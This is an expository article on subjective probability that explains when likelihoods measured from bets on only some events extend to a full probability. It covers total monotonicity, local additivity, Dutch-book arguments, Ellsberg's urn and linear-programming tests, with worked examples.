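# Total monotonicity and the extension of locally additive likelihoods to a probability on the full state space

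## States, events, capacities and the extension question

In the theory of subjective probability, a person's choices between bets are evidence of how likely she thinks events are. Those choices usually concern only some of the relevant events. The extension problem is whether the likelihoods inferred from these choices all come from one probability over all the ways the uncertainty could resolve. Total monotonicity is a family of inequalities modelled on the inclusion–exclusion formula for counting overlapping sets. Every probability satisfies them, and so do some non-additive measures of likelihood, including Dempster–Shafer belief functions.

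Suppose a town will award a building contract to exactly one of three firms, a, b or c, and Dana bets only on pairs of firms. A ticket that pays 1 if a or b wins is worth 0.6 to her. A ticket on b or c is worth 0.7, and so is a ticket on a or c. (Payoffs are in units of utility, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect these values.) One probability fits all three values. Since "a or b" has likelihood 0.6, c must have 0.4. In the same way, the other two tickets give a and b 0.3 each, and the three probabilities add up to 1.

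Now suppose the first ticket is worth 0.5 and the other two are still worth 0.7. The same subtraction gives 0.5 for c, 0.3 for a and 0.3 for b. These add up to 1.1, so no probability fits all three ticket values. This is hard to see by inspection, because any two of the ticket values do fit some probability.

By the end, a reader should be able to check directly whether a probability fits a list of measured likelihoods, test a capacity for total monotonicity, construct the probability when one exists, and interpret the result. The number of states is finite throughout, except in cases explicitly identified as infinite.

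### What the bets measure

A state is one complete way the uncertainty can resolve. States are mutually exclusive, and the state space W is the set of all of them, here {a, b, c}. An event is a subset of W, so {a, b} is the event that a or b wins. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, observe that economic models almost universally start from a given W and a probability over it. Three states make eight events and ten states make 1,024, so bets on every event are rarely available. The measured family M is the set of events to which the preference assigns a likelihood, and it always includes W and the empty set ∅. Dana's M consists of those two and the three pairs. The likelihood of an event A in M is v(A), so v({a, b}) = 0.6.

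Some families of events have enough structure to make the extension problem easy. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley 2020) defines an algebra as a family that contains W, the union of any two of its members, and the complement of each member. The family {∅, {a, b}, {c}, W} is an algebra, but Dana's family is not, because it contains {a, b} without its complement {c}.

A (finitely additive) probability on an algebra assigns each event a nonnegative number, assigns W the number 1, and satisfies p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B) whenever A and B are disjoint. On a finite state space, the probabilities of single states determine all the others. If a, b and c have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then the event {a, b} has probability 0.6. A capacity is 0 on ∅, 1 on W, and never decreases when states are added to an event, but it need not be additive. For example, the function that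 assigns 0 to each single state, 1/2 to each pair and 1 to W = {a, b, c} is a capacity but not a probability.

Local additivity is additivity restricted to the measured events, which are those in M. It requires that v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B) whenever A and B are disjoint and A, B and A ∪ B are all measured. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call it weak additivity. If M contains {a}, {b} and {a, b}, the values 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 satisfy it, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 do not. The condition never applies in Dana's family, because any two pairs drawn from three firms share a firm. Any numbers she assigns therefore satisfy it, including the ones that fit no probability.

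### Extensions and dominating probabilities

An extension of v is a probability on all events that gives every measured event exactly its measured likelihood. The probability 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 extends Dana's original numbers. A dominating probability need only give every measured event at least its measured likelihood, which is a weaker demand. Moving the value of a single ticket separates the two ideas:

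| Ticket on a or b | Implied values of a, b, c | Extension | Dominating probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 (total 1.1) | none | several, such as 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 (total 1) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 only |
| 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 (total 0.9) | none | none |

In the philosophical literature, Kelley calls likelihoods that have an extension "coherent" and the measured family an "opinion set". The idea of coherence goes back to Bruno de Finetti. In *How to assess coherent beliefs*, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021) explain that he needed it because the usual axioms of probability are too weak on an arbitrary family of events, so a stronger condition has to replace them.

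De Finetti gave two reasons why likelihoods with no extension are a problem, and the first row of the table illustrates both. Suppose Dana will buy or sell each ticket at the value she puts on it. A customer buys all three for 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.9. Exactly two of the three tickets pay whichever firm wins, so the customer collects 2 and Dana loses 0.1 for certain.

De Finetti's other answer concerns accuracy and doesn't require a trading partner. The Brier score of a set of likelihoods is the sum of the squared gaps between each likelihood and the truth (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Dana's 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 score 0.83 if a or b wins and 0.43 if c wins. Raising each number by 1/30 makes them sum to 2, which gives them an extension, and lowers the score by 1/300 in all three states. Kelley states the general theorem that likelihoods on a finite family have an extension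 exactly when no rival set of likelihoods scores better in every state. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues later proved it for a wider class of scores.

Both arguments have premises one can reject. The first assumes that Dana will trade in either direction at a single price, and the second assumes that she cares about accuracy as such scores measure it. The second also depends on finiteness. Kelley takes the natural numbers as states, measures the events "n is at least N" for every N, and gives them the likelihoods 1/√(N+1). These likelihoods have an extension, but their total Brier score is infinite in every state, so likelihoods that match the truth at any chosen state score better in every state. Both are arguments that likelihoods *ought* to have an extension, and one has to compute separately whether a given person's likelihoods do have one.

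### No probability, or too many

Measurements can fail to determine a probability either because no probability fits them or because several do, and the two failures need opposite remedies.

On a finite state space an extension is a solution of a linear system. The unknowns are the numbers p(w), one for each state. They must be nonnegative and sum to 1, and for each measured event A they must satisfy

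$$\sum_{w \in A} p(w) = v(A).$$

When no extension exists, the equations and sign conditions contradict one another. Further bets cannot resolve the contradiction, since each new measurement adds an equation without removing any. If Dana values the first ticket at 0.5, for example, asking her about a bet on *a* alone would not help, and she would have to revise one of her earlier answers.

Non-uniqueness is the milder problem. Let M be {∅, {a, b}, {c}, W} with likelihoods 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Any split of the 0.6 between a and b gives an extension, so p(a) can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6. One more bet, on a alone, would determine the extension. Each measured event corresponds to a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each state it contains. Having as many linearly independent rows as states ensures at most one extension. Dana's three pairs give (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), which are independent,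 so her answers have at most one extension.

When M is an algebra, an extension always exists, though it may not be unique. Every nonempty member of a finite algebra is a disjoint union of atoms, the algebra's smallest nonempty members. Local additivity then amounts to full additivity on M, and dividing each atom's likelihood among its states in any proportions gives an extension. Non-existence therefore comes from gaps in the measured family, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin attribute it to this scarcity of measured events.

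Much of the classical theory avoids both problems by assuming a rich supply of events. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), for instance, derives a unique countably additive probability from axioms on preference, including one called Event Richness. (Countable additivity is additivity over infinite sequences of disjoint events. On a finite state space, it is equivalent to finite additivity.) The extension question arises for preferences with less structure.

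Petturiti and Vantaggi note that when several extensions exist, the smallest values they give to each event form a measure of likelihood, as do the largest. These measures are in general non-additive. In the example with {a, b} at 0.6 and {c} at 0.4, the extensions give {a, c} at least 0.4 and at most 1.

The lower figure is the value given by the inner extension of v, which assigns each event the largest likelihood of any measured event contained in it. The largest measured event inside {a, c} is {c}, so {a, c} gets 0.4. The only measured event inside {a} is ∅, so {a} gets 0. The inner extension is a capacity on all events, and it agrees with v on the measured events provided v never gives a larger measured event a smaller value.

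### The total monotonicity inequality

A capacity v on all events is totally monotone if, for every finite list of events A₁, …, Aₙ,

$$v\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} A_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_{\emptyset \neq I \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, v\Big(\bigcap_{i \in I} A_i\Big).$$

The sum runs over all nonempty selections I from the list. Single events enter with a plus sign, intersections of two with a minus, intersections of three with a plus, and so on. For two events the inequality reads

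$$v(A \cup B) \ge v(A) + v(B) - v(A \cap B),$$

and for three

$$v(A \cup B \cup C) \ge v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(A \cap B) - v(A \cap C) - v(B \cap C) + v(A \cap B \cap C).$$

The longer lists add real constraints. Take again the capacity with 0 on single firms, 1/2 on pairs and 1 on W. Any two pairs satisfy the two-event inequality with nothing to spare, 1 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. All three pairs together would need 1 ≥ 3/2. (A shorter test goes through the mass function, a set of numbers computed from v that are all nonnegative exactly when v is totally monotone.)

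A probability satisfies every one of these inequalities with equality. To see this, follow a single state w that lies in exactly k of the listed events, with k at least 1. On the left p(w) counts once. On the right it counts k times through the single events, minus once for each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs of events that contain it, plus once for each triple, and so on. By the binomial theorem

$$\binom{k}{1} - \binom{k}{2} + \binom{k}{3} - \cdots = 1 - (1-1)^k = 1,$$

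so p(w) counts once on the right as well. States outside all the events count on neither side.

Inequality arises when some likelihood attaches to an event but not to any smaller part of it. In the example with 0.6 on {a, b} and 0.4 on {c}, the inner extension assigns 0 to {a} and to {b} but 0.6 to their union. Petturiti and Vantaggi note that the inner extension of a probability from an algebra to any larger algebra is totally monotone. Measuring a probability on only some events therefore yields a totally monotone capacity, provided those events form an algebra.

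Dana's original numbers, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, show why the proviso is needed. They have an extension, but their inner extension fails the two-event inequality for {a, b} and {b, c}, because the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0 = 1.3 and the left-hand side is 1. The failure arises because the inner extension assigns 0 to {b}, where the true extension assigns 0.3. So failing the monotonicity test on the inner extension does not, in general, prove that no probability exists. Passing it guarantees a dominating probability, but that probability may not be an extension.

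### Adding complement symmetry

A totally monotone capacity need not be a probability. In *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) describe a suspect for whom there is evidence of innocence, with weight p, and no evidence of guilt. They give "innocent" the value p, "guilty" the value 0, and "guilty or innocent" the value 1. This capacity is totally monotone, but it is not a probability when p is below 1, because the values of "guilty" and "innocent" sum to p instead of 1.

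Requiring that they do is enough to restore additivity. A capacity on all events is a probability exactly when it is totally monotone and v(A) + v(not A) = 1 for every event A. A probability clearly has both properties. For the converse, take disjoint events A and B. Since v(A ∩ B) = 0, the two-event inequality gives v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B). Now apply the same inequality to the complements of A and B. Their union is W, because no state lies in both A and B, and their intersection is the complement of A ∪ B, so

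$$1 \ge [1 - v(A)] + [1 - v(B)] - [1 - v(A \cup B)].$$

Rearranging gives v(A ∪ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B), and the two bounds together give equality. The proof uses only lists of two events, so under complement symmetry the two-event inequality implies the inequalities for all longer lists.

Complement symmetry without monotonicity does not suffice either. Suppose an event has value 1 if it contains a majority of the firms and 0 otherwise, so each single firm has 0, and each pair and W have 1. The values of every event and its complement then sum to 1. But additivity fails, because {a} and {b} each have 0 and {a, b} has 1. The two-event inequality also fails for {a, b} and {b, c}, since it would require 1 ≥ 2.

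## What a preference over bets measures

Dana's ticket values summarise her choices. A ticket on a or b is worth 0.6 to her if she is indifferent between holding it and receiving 0.6 for certain. An analyst can find that amount by offering her a sure payment in place of the ticket and raising it until she accepts. An event has likelihood 0.4 if she is indifferent between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs.

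This method needs payoffs in units of utility. Suppose the prize is $100 and Dana dislikes risk. She might accept a sure $35 instead of a bet that she thinks has a 40% chance of winning, and the analyst would wrongly record 0.35. In *A General Theory for Quantifying Beliefs*, Sarin and Wakker (1992) avoid the problem by comparing bets with each other. They start from a rich family of reference events, such as the outcomes of a roulette wheel, on which the agent's choices reveal a probability. The analyst then looks for a set of wheel outcomes that Dana would bet on exactly as gladly as on rain. If that set has probability 0.4, rain gets likelihood 0.4. Both bets have the same two payoffs, so her attitude to money doesn't affect the comparison. Sarin and Wakker also give an example in which different reference families satisfy their axioms but lead to different likelihoods.

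Both methods measure willingness to bet, which can differ from belief. Sarin and Wakker note that when people don't know the proportion of yellow and white balls in an urn, they bet cautiously on either colour, so each colour gets a likelihood below 0.5. Someone may also prefer betting on sport to betting on politics even when the two events seem equally likely to her.

### Building the states from the bets

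The analyst also has to know which event each bet concerns. In most models she supplies the state space herself, but in the July 2023 version of *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin derive it from the agent's choices. They start with a set L of statements, such as "firm a wins". A bet, written x_Φ, pays x if at least one statement on a list Φ is true, and nothing otherwise. Their data are the agent's preferences among all such bets.

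The agent perceives that Φ implies Ψ if adding the statements in Φ never changes the value of a bet that already includes those in Ψ. For example, someone who holds a bet on "a or b wins" should see no value in adding "a wins" to it.

A single comparison isn't enough to establish this. Suppose an agent values tickets on a, on "a or b" and on "a or c" at 0.3 each, and a ticket on all three firms at 1. Adding "b wins" to the ticket on a adds nothing to its value, but adding it to the ticket on "a or c" adds 0.7. She therefore doesn't think that b's winning implies a's winning, which is why the definition covers every bet that includes Ψ.

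The state space represents these implications by sets. Each list Φ corresponds to an event t(Φ), and three conditions tie the events to the choices:

- t(Φ) lies inside t(Ψ) exactly when the agent perceives that Φ implies Ψ.
- t(Φ) is empty exactly when Φ is null, meaning that adding Φ to a bet never changes its value.
- Any state in both t(Φ) and t(Ψ) also lies in some t(Γ) contained in both.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that such a state space exists whenever the preference is reflexive and transitive. If the agent distinguishes only finitely many lists, the state space is also unique once one removes redundant states. The measured family M then consists of the events t(Φ) together with ∅, and W is the event for the full list L.

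These states describe the problem as the agent sees it, which may not be how a logician would see it. One of their examples compares "the S&P 500 goes up tomorrow" with "the S&P 500 goes up tomorrow and the millionth prime is greater than 15,000,000". The claim about the prime is true, so the two statements are equivalent. Someone who doesn't know this may pay more for a bet on the first. If she does, her state space must contain a state in which the first statement is true and the second is false.

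Dana's tickets fail the condition on overlaps. The events {a, b} and {b, c} share the state b, so some measured event would have to contain b and lie inside both. The only such event is {b}, and Dana has no ticket on b alone. If the analyst saw only her choices among the three tickets and combinations of them, the derived state space would have one state per ticket, and the tickets would look mutually exclusive. To measure the three events as pairs of states, the analyst must therefore already know that the states are a, b and c.

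### From a ranking to numbers

Implications fix the events but not how likely they are. For that, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use five axioms:

- A1 (order): the agent can compare any two bets, and her preferences are transitive and continuous.
- A2 (event monotonicity): if she perceives that Φ implies Ψ, then a bet of x on Ψ is at least as good as a bet of x on Φ.
- A3 (groundedness): all bets that pay 0 are equally good, whatever their winning conditions.
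- A4 (payoff monotonicity): a higher payoff is never worse, and it is strictly better exactly when the list is not null.
- A5 (linearity): multiplying the payoffs of two bets by the same number preserves her preference between them.

Their Theorem 10 states that a preference satisfies A1–A5 exactly when there are a state space of the kind just described and a capacity v on M such that

$$x_\Phi \succsim y_\Psi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\,v(t(\Phi)) \;\ge\; y\,v(t(\Psi)).$$

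The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as". The agent ranks bets by payoff times likelihood. The agent prefers a bet of 10 on an event with likelihood 0.3 to a bet of 4 on an event with likelihood 0.7, because 3 is more than 2.8.

The proof generalizes the sure-payment method, with a bet on the full list L serving as the sure payment. It considers two groups of sure payments, those at least as good as a bet of 1 on Φ and those no better. By A1, every payment belongs to at least one group, and both groups are closed. Neither is empty. The payments form an unbroken half-line, so two nonempty closed sets that cover it must share a point. The agent is indifferent between that shared payment and the bet. By A4 there is only one such payment, and by A2 it is at most 1. This payment is v(t(Φ)). By A5, a bet of x on Φ is worth x times this payment, so any two bets can be compared by comparing their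 equivalent sure payments.

None of the five axioms requires additivity, but A4 excludes some capacities because it requires every measured event other than ∅ to have positive likelihood. For example, it excludes the capacity that assigns 0 to each single firm, 1/2 to each pair and 1 to W. Under this capacity, adding "b wins" to a ticket on a raises the ticket's value from 0 to 1/2, so "b wins" is not null. A4 then requires a ticket on b alone to have positive value, but the capacity gives it 0.

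That restriction matters because a capacity that reflects missing evidence often assigns 0 to a possible event. The restriction comes from the definition of "null". In a draft dated December 2022, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin instead called a list null if the agent is indifferent between all payoffs on it. Under that definition, "b wins" is null in the example, so its value of 0 is allowed.

### When disjoint events must add up

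A1–A5 allow Dana to value a ticket on a at 0.3, a ticket on b at 0.3 and a ticket on "a or b" at 0.8. Axiom A6, which Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call subjective independence, rules this out. It applies to lists Φ and Ψ that the agent perceives as disjoint, meaning that only null lists imply both. If a bet of 1 on Φ is exactly as good as a bet of x on the combined list, a bet of 1 on Ψ must be exactly as good as a bet of 1 − x on it.

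In the example, a bet of 1 on a is as good as a bet of 0.375 on "a or b", because 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. A6 then requires a bet of 1 on b to be worth 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, but Dana values it at only 0.3.

The general argument is just as short. Let A and B be the events for the two lists, and suppose A ∪ B is measured too. The first indifference gives v(A) = x·v(A ∪ B), and A6 gives v(B) = (1 − x)·v(A ∪ B). Adding them yields

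$$v(A) + v(B) = v(A \cup B),$$

which is local additivity.

Their Theorem 11 states that A6 and local additivity are equivalent. This is true if the event for a combined list is always the union of the separate events. Without that assumption, local additivity does not imply A6, as Dana's three tickets show. In the state space derived from those tickets alone, each ticket has its own state, but any two tickets together are a sure win. The event for two tickets is therefore all of W, which is larger than the union of their two states. Local additivity does not apply here, so her values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 satisfy it trivially, but A6 would require any two ticket values to sum to 1.

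Under that assumption, A6 yields only local additivity. It does not restrict how the likelihoods of two overlapping events relate to those of their union and intersection. A preference can therefore satisfy all six axioms and still have no extension, as a three-state example in the same paper shows. Guaranteeing an additive measure requires a stronger axiom.

These likelihood results are from the 2023 version. The January 2026 version by Piermont and Zuazo-Garin keeps the bets, the perceived implications and the derived state space, but omits A1–A6 and both theorems. To evaluate acts with several possible payoffs, it simply assumes a probability on W. *Supplemental Material to Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2025) still requires preferences over bets to have the payoff-times-likelihood form, but doesn't restate the axioms behind it.

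### Why some events go unmeasured

The simplest reason for a gap in M is that no available bet describes the event. Sarin and Wakker deliberately allow this. In their example, the events of interest are rain, cloudy and sunshine, and the analyst need not include "rain or cloudy".

In other cases the bets exist but the choices don't fit any probability. In the standard example, due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they consider red more likely. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they consider black more likely.

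*Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events* (Epstein and Zhang, 2001) uses such reversals to decide which events have probabilities. Roughly, an event T is unambiguous if changing the payoff on T never reverses the agent's preference between betting on one event outside T and betting on another, and if the complement of T passes the same test. Yellow fails because adding a prize on yellow reverses the preference between red and black. Black fails by symmetry, since the same person would prefer red to yellow and reverse that preference once black also wins. Red and "black or yellow" both pass.

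For this person, M is therefore {∅, {red}, {black, yellow}, W}. Both the measured family and the likelihoods come from her preferences, so two people can differ in which events have probabilities as well as in the probabilities themselves. Zhang's (2002) definition is stricter and also rules out the kind of expected utility violations that Maurice Allais described.

Sarin and Wakker's method would also assign likelihoods to black and yellow in the same urn, but v would then no longer be additive. One can thus describe the same choices with a small measured family on which v is additive or with a larger one on which it isn't.

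The small family is harder to identify in general than in the urn example. *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?*, a critique of Epstein and Zhang's paper, constructs well-behaved preferences that show Ellsberg's pattern even among events that pass Epstein and Zhang's test. This can happen when many events pass the test. The critique conjectures that any purely behavioural definition has this problem, not only Epstein and Zhang's.

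In *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility*, Amarante and Filiz (2004) studied agents who judge each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. They found that, for such agents, one of Epstein and Zhang's continuity axioms is fundamentally incompatible with their own definition and with Zhang's. So it seems safer to treat a measured family obtained this way as a modelling choice than as something the agent's choices alone determine.

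### What the measured family is closed under

A family is closed under an operation if applying it to measured events always gives another measured event. Closure determines where local additivity has any force. Four cases matter most:

| Closed under | Example | Where local additivity applies |
|---|---|---|
| Complements and all unions (an algebra) | ∅, {a, b}, {c}, W | to every disjoint pair |
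| Complements and disjoint unions | ∅, {red, blue}, {green, white}, {red, green}, {blue, white}, W | to every disjoint pair |
| Intersections | ∅, {rain}, {cloudy}, {sunshine}, W | only where the union happens to be measured; here, to no nonempty pair |
| Unions only | Dana's family: ∅, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, W | to every disjoint pair; here, there is no nonempty one |

The second example describes an urn with balls of four colours. Dana knows that half the balls are red or blue and that half are red or green, so she also knows that the complement of each event has probability one half. She doesn't know the share of red balls, which could be anything from zero to one half. Events with known probabilities form a family closed under complements and disjoint unions, but not necessarily under intersections. If A and B are disjoint, their probabilities determine that of A ∪ B, but if they overlap,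 one also needs the probability of A ∩ B. Epstein and Zhang's unambiguous events have the same structure under their axioms. They are closed under complements because the definition applies the same test to an event T and its complement.

A family can also belong to more than one of these types. The family containing ∅, {a}, {a, b} and W is closed under unions and intersections but not under complements. Any family closed under unions and intersections is a lattice of sets. On a finite state space, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's construction produces a lattice whenever combined lists correspond to unions. By their third condition, the overlap of two measured events is either empty or a union of smaller measured events, so closure under unions puts it in M. A family closed under both intersections and complements is an algebra, since A ∪ B is the complement of the event that neither A nor B occurs.

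The total monotonicity inequality includes the likelihoods of intersections. For {a, b} and {b, c}, the two-event inequality contains the term v({b}), which is a measured likelihood if the family is closed under intersections. Dana has never bet on b alone, so an analyst who wants to test the inequality on her tickets must first get a value for {b} from another source.

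## How local additivity can hold when no probability exists

Dana's family of tickets leaves the overlaps unmeasured, but measuring them doesn't guarantee a probability. In the July 2023 version of their paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give an example with three states, 1, 2 and 3, and these likelihoods:

| Measured event | ∅ | {2} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

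This family is closed under unions and intersections. The likelihoods are locally additive because every nonempty measured event contains state 2, so no two of them are disjoint. But no probability on the full state space matches these likelihoods. It would have to give state 3 probability 0 because {1, 2} has likelihood 1, and state 1 probability 0 because {2, 3} has likelihood 1. State 2 would then have probability 1, but its measured likelihood is 1/2.

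Counting states gives the same contradiction. Every probability p satisfies

$$p(\{1,2\}) + p(\{2,3\}) = p(W) + p(\{2\}),$$

because both sides count state 2 twice and the other states once. The measured likelihoods are 2 on the left and 1.5 on the right. (Total monotonicity would rule this out, since it requires the right side to be at least as large as the left.) If Dana held these likelihoods, a customer could sell her tickets on {1, 2} and {2, 3} for 2 and buy tickets on {2} and W from her for 1.5. The payouts cancel in every state, and the customer keeps 0.5.

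The likelihoods of 1 are a problem in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's framework, which derives the states from the agent's choices. An agent with these likelihoods never gains from adding state 3 to a ticket that covers {1, 2}, so by their definition she perceives that W implies {1, 2}. The derived state space would therefore treat {1, 2}, {2, 3} and W as a single event, and a probability would fit. Lowering the likelihoods of {1, 2} and {2, 3} to 0.9 avoids this. The preference then satisfies all six axioms, A1–A6, but still has no extension, because 0.9 + 0.9 is more than 1 + 1/2.

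### When local additivity applies and still isn't enough

In that example local additivity has nothing to check. It can also pass real checks and still miss a contradiction. Suppose three judges, X, Y and Z, each vote yes or no, and Dana bets only on whether two named judges will agree. Four states are enough to describe these bets. In states 1, 2 and 3, the judge who votes alone is X, Y and Z respectively, and in state 4 all three agree. Her likelihoods are:

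| Judges | They disagree | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | {1, 2}: 0.8 | {3, 4}: 0.2 |
| X and Z | {1, 3}: 0.8 | {2, 4}: 0.2 |
| Y and Z | {2, 3}: 0.8 | {1, 4}: 0.2 |

Together with ∅ and W, these are all the events with an even number of states. The family also contains the complement of each event in it. Two different pairs of states are disjoint only if they are complements, and their likelihoods then add up to 1, as local additivity requires.

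A probability would have to satisfy p(1) + p(2) = p(1) + p(3) = p(2) + p(3) = 0.8. The only solution gives 0.4 to each of states 1, 2 and 3. These sum to 1.2, so state 4 would need probability −0.2.

Three judges with two possible votes can't all disagree with one another, so at most two of the three pairs disagree. Tickets on the three disagreements cost Dana 2.4 in total. They pay 2 if the vote is split and nothing if it is unanimous, so she loses at least 0.4.

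The same calculation works for other values. If the three disagreements have likelihoods a, b and c, in the order of the table, the equations give

$$p(1)=\tfrac{a+b-c}{2},\quad p(2)=\tfrac{a+c-b}{2},\quad p(3)=\tfrac{b+c-a}{2},\quad p(4)=1-\tfrac{a+b+c}{2}.$$

An extension exists exactly when none of these is negative, which means that a + b + c is at most 2 and none of the three exceeds the sum of the other two. But local additivity holds for any a, b and c between 0 and 1, as long as each agreement gets the remaining likelihood. The combinations that have an extension form a tetrahedron with one third of the volume of the unit cube, so most locally additive likelihoods in this family have no extension.

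Any two of the three values are compatible, though, so an analyst who checked Dana's answers two at a time would find nothing wrong. If a and b are both 0.8, a probability exists for every c from 0 to 0.4.

### Likelihoods that fit many probabilities

Ellsberg's urn has the opposite problem. The measured likelihoods are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The extensions give red, black and yellow the probabilities

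$$\left(\tfrac13,\; t,\; \tfrac23 - t\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le \tfrac23.$$

People usually prefer red to black, which fits any t below 1/3, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which fits any t above 1/3. Each choice agrees with some extension, but no extension agrees with both. So the measured events can have an extension even when no probability explains a person's choices over all events.

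In the urn with four colours, half the balls are red or blue and half are red or green. The extensions give red, blue, green and white the probabilities

$$\left(s,\; \tfrac12 - s,\; \tfrac12 - s,\; s\right), \qquad 0 \le s \le \tfrac12.$$

At one extreme every ball is blue or green, and at the other every ball is red or white. The event "red or white" has probability 2s, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The measurements do constrain some unmeasured events, since red and white must be equally likely, as must blue and green.

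This urn has the same structure as the judges example with one question left out. If red, blue, green and white are states 1 to 4, the two known facts set a and b to 1/2, and c is the unmeasured likelihood of "blue or green". With these values, every c from 0 to 1 has an extension, but when a and b are 0.8, only values of c up to 0.4 do. So how much the known likelihoods restrict the next one depends on their values as well as on which events are measured.

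### The direct test

On a finite state space, one can test for an extension without checking local additivity. The test is whether the linear system for the state probabilities has a nonnegative solution, which standard linear programming software can determine.

A slightly different version of the problem gives more information when there is no extension. It looks for the probability with the smallest total gap from the measured likelihoods:

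$$\min_{p}\; \sum_{A \in M} |p(A) - v(A)|.$$

Replacing each absolute value with two nonnegative unknowns, one for any excess and one for any shortfall, makes this linear. The minimum is 0 exactly when v has an extension.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose optimal value is the same whenever both have solutions. Here the dual describes a customer who trades with Dana at her own prices. For each event, he can buy or sell at most one ticket, or any fraction of one. Let λ(A) be the number of tickets on A that he sells to her, with a negative number if he buys from her. He chooses these quantities to make his profit in the worst state as large as possible:

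$$\max_{|\lambda(A)| \le 1}\; \min_{w \in W}\; \sum_{A \in M} \lambda(A)\,\big[v(A) - 1_A(w)\big].$$

The ticket pays 1_A(w), which is 1 if state w is in A and 0 otherwise. By duality, the smallest total gap between Dana's likelihoods and a probability equals the largest profit the customer can guarantee himself.

Both values are 0.5 in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's example. The probability that assigns 1 to state 2 differs from the likelihoods only on {2}, by 0.5. The customer can guarantee a profit of 0.5 by selling bets on {1, 2} and {2, 3} and buying a bet on {2}.

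For the judges, the total error and the customer's guaranteed profit are both 0.8. Giving probability 1/3 to each of states 1, 2 and 3 produces an error of 2/15 on each of the six likelihoods, for a total of 0.8. The customer sells the three disagreement tickets for 2.4 and buys the three agreement tickets for 0.6, which leaves him with 1.8. After collecting on the tickets he bought, he pays out at most 1, so he makes at least 0.8.

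The bettor's guaranteed profit can't exceed the total gap. Under any probability p, his average profit is the sum of λ(A)[v(A) − p(A)], which is at most the total gap because no λ(A) exceeds 1 in absolute value. His guaranteed profit is his worst result, which can't be better than his average.

The converse has a geometric explanation. Each state has a list with a 1 for every measured event that occurs and a 0 for every one that doesn't, which Kelley calls an omniscient credence function. The likelihoods that extend to a probability are exactly the weighted averages of these lists, with the state probabilities as weights. If v lies outside the region these averages fill, a flat surface separates v from the region, and its coefficients give the number of each ticket for the customer to trade. For the three disagreement tickets, one such surface is a + b + c = 2.

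Kelley also notes that if likelihoods on a countably infinite family have no extension, the likelihoods on some finite part of that family have none either. So a finite number of tickets is always enough to show the contradiction.

### The cost of the direct test

Linear programs are tractable when someone can list the states, but the number of states can grow very quickly. If a state specifies the answers to k unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 2^k states. Twenty questions give more than a million states, and thirty give more than a billion.

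Two facts make it easier to test whether an extension exists. First, one can merge states that belong to exactly the same measured events. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow can count as one state. Second, if an extension exists, some extension gives positive probability to no more states than there are independent equations. With ten measured events besides ∅ and W, at most eleven states need positive probability, even if W has a billion.

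Such a short solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. Suppose Dana gives likelihood 1 to each of many complicated statements built from the same yes-or-no questions. An extension exists exactly when some set of answers makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a set of answers exists is the satisfiability problem in computer science, and no known method solves every case quickly.

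### Horn and Tarski's criterion

One can also express the test as a condition on the likelihoods alone, without mentioning state probabilities. Horn and Tarski (1948), in *Measures in Boolean algebras*, called likelihoods that satisfy such a condition a partial measure. Take any two finite lists of measured events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₙ, with repetitions allowed. If every state belongs to at least as many of the B's as of the A's, then

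$$v(A_1) + \cdots + v(A_m) \;\le\; v(B_1) + \cdots + v(B_n).$$

Nonnegative likelihoods with v(W) = 1 have an extension exactly when they pass this test for every pair of lists. Three of the examples so far fail it:

| Likelihoods | A's | B's | Required inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's example | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {2}, W | 2 ≤ 1.5 |
| The three judges | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | W, W | 2.4 ≤ 2 |
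| Dana's building-contract tickets at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 | W, W | {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | 2 ≤ 1.9 |

Every probability satisfies this condition because each side of the inequality is how many of its listed events occur, on average. If every state belongs to at least as many B's as A's, the average for the B's is at least as large as the average for the A's.

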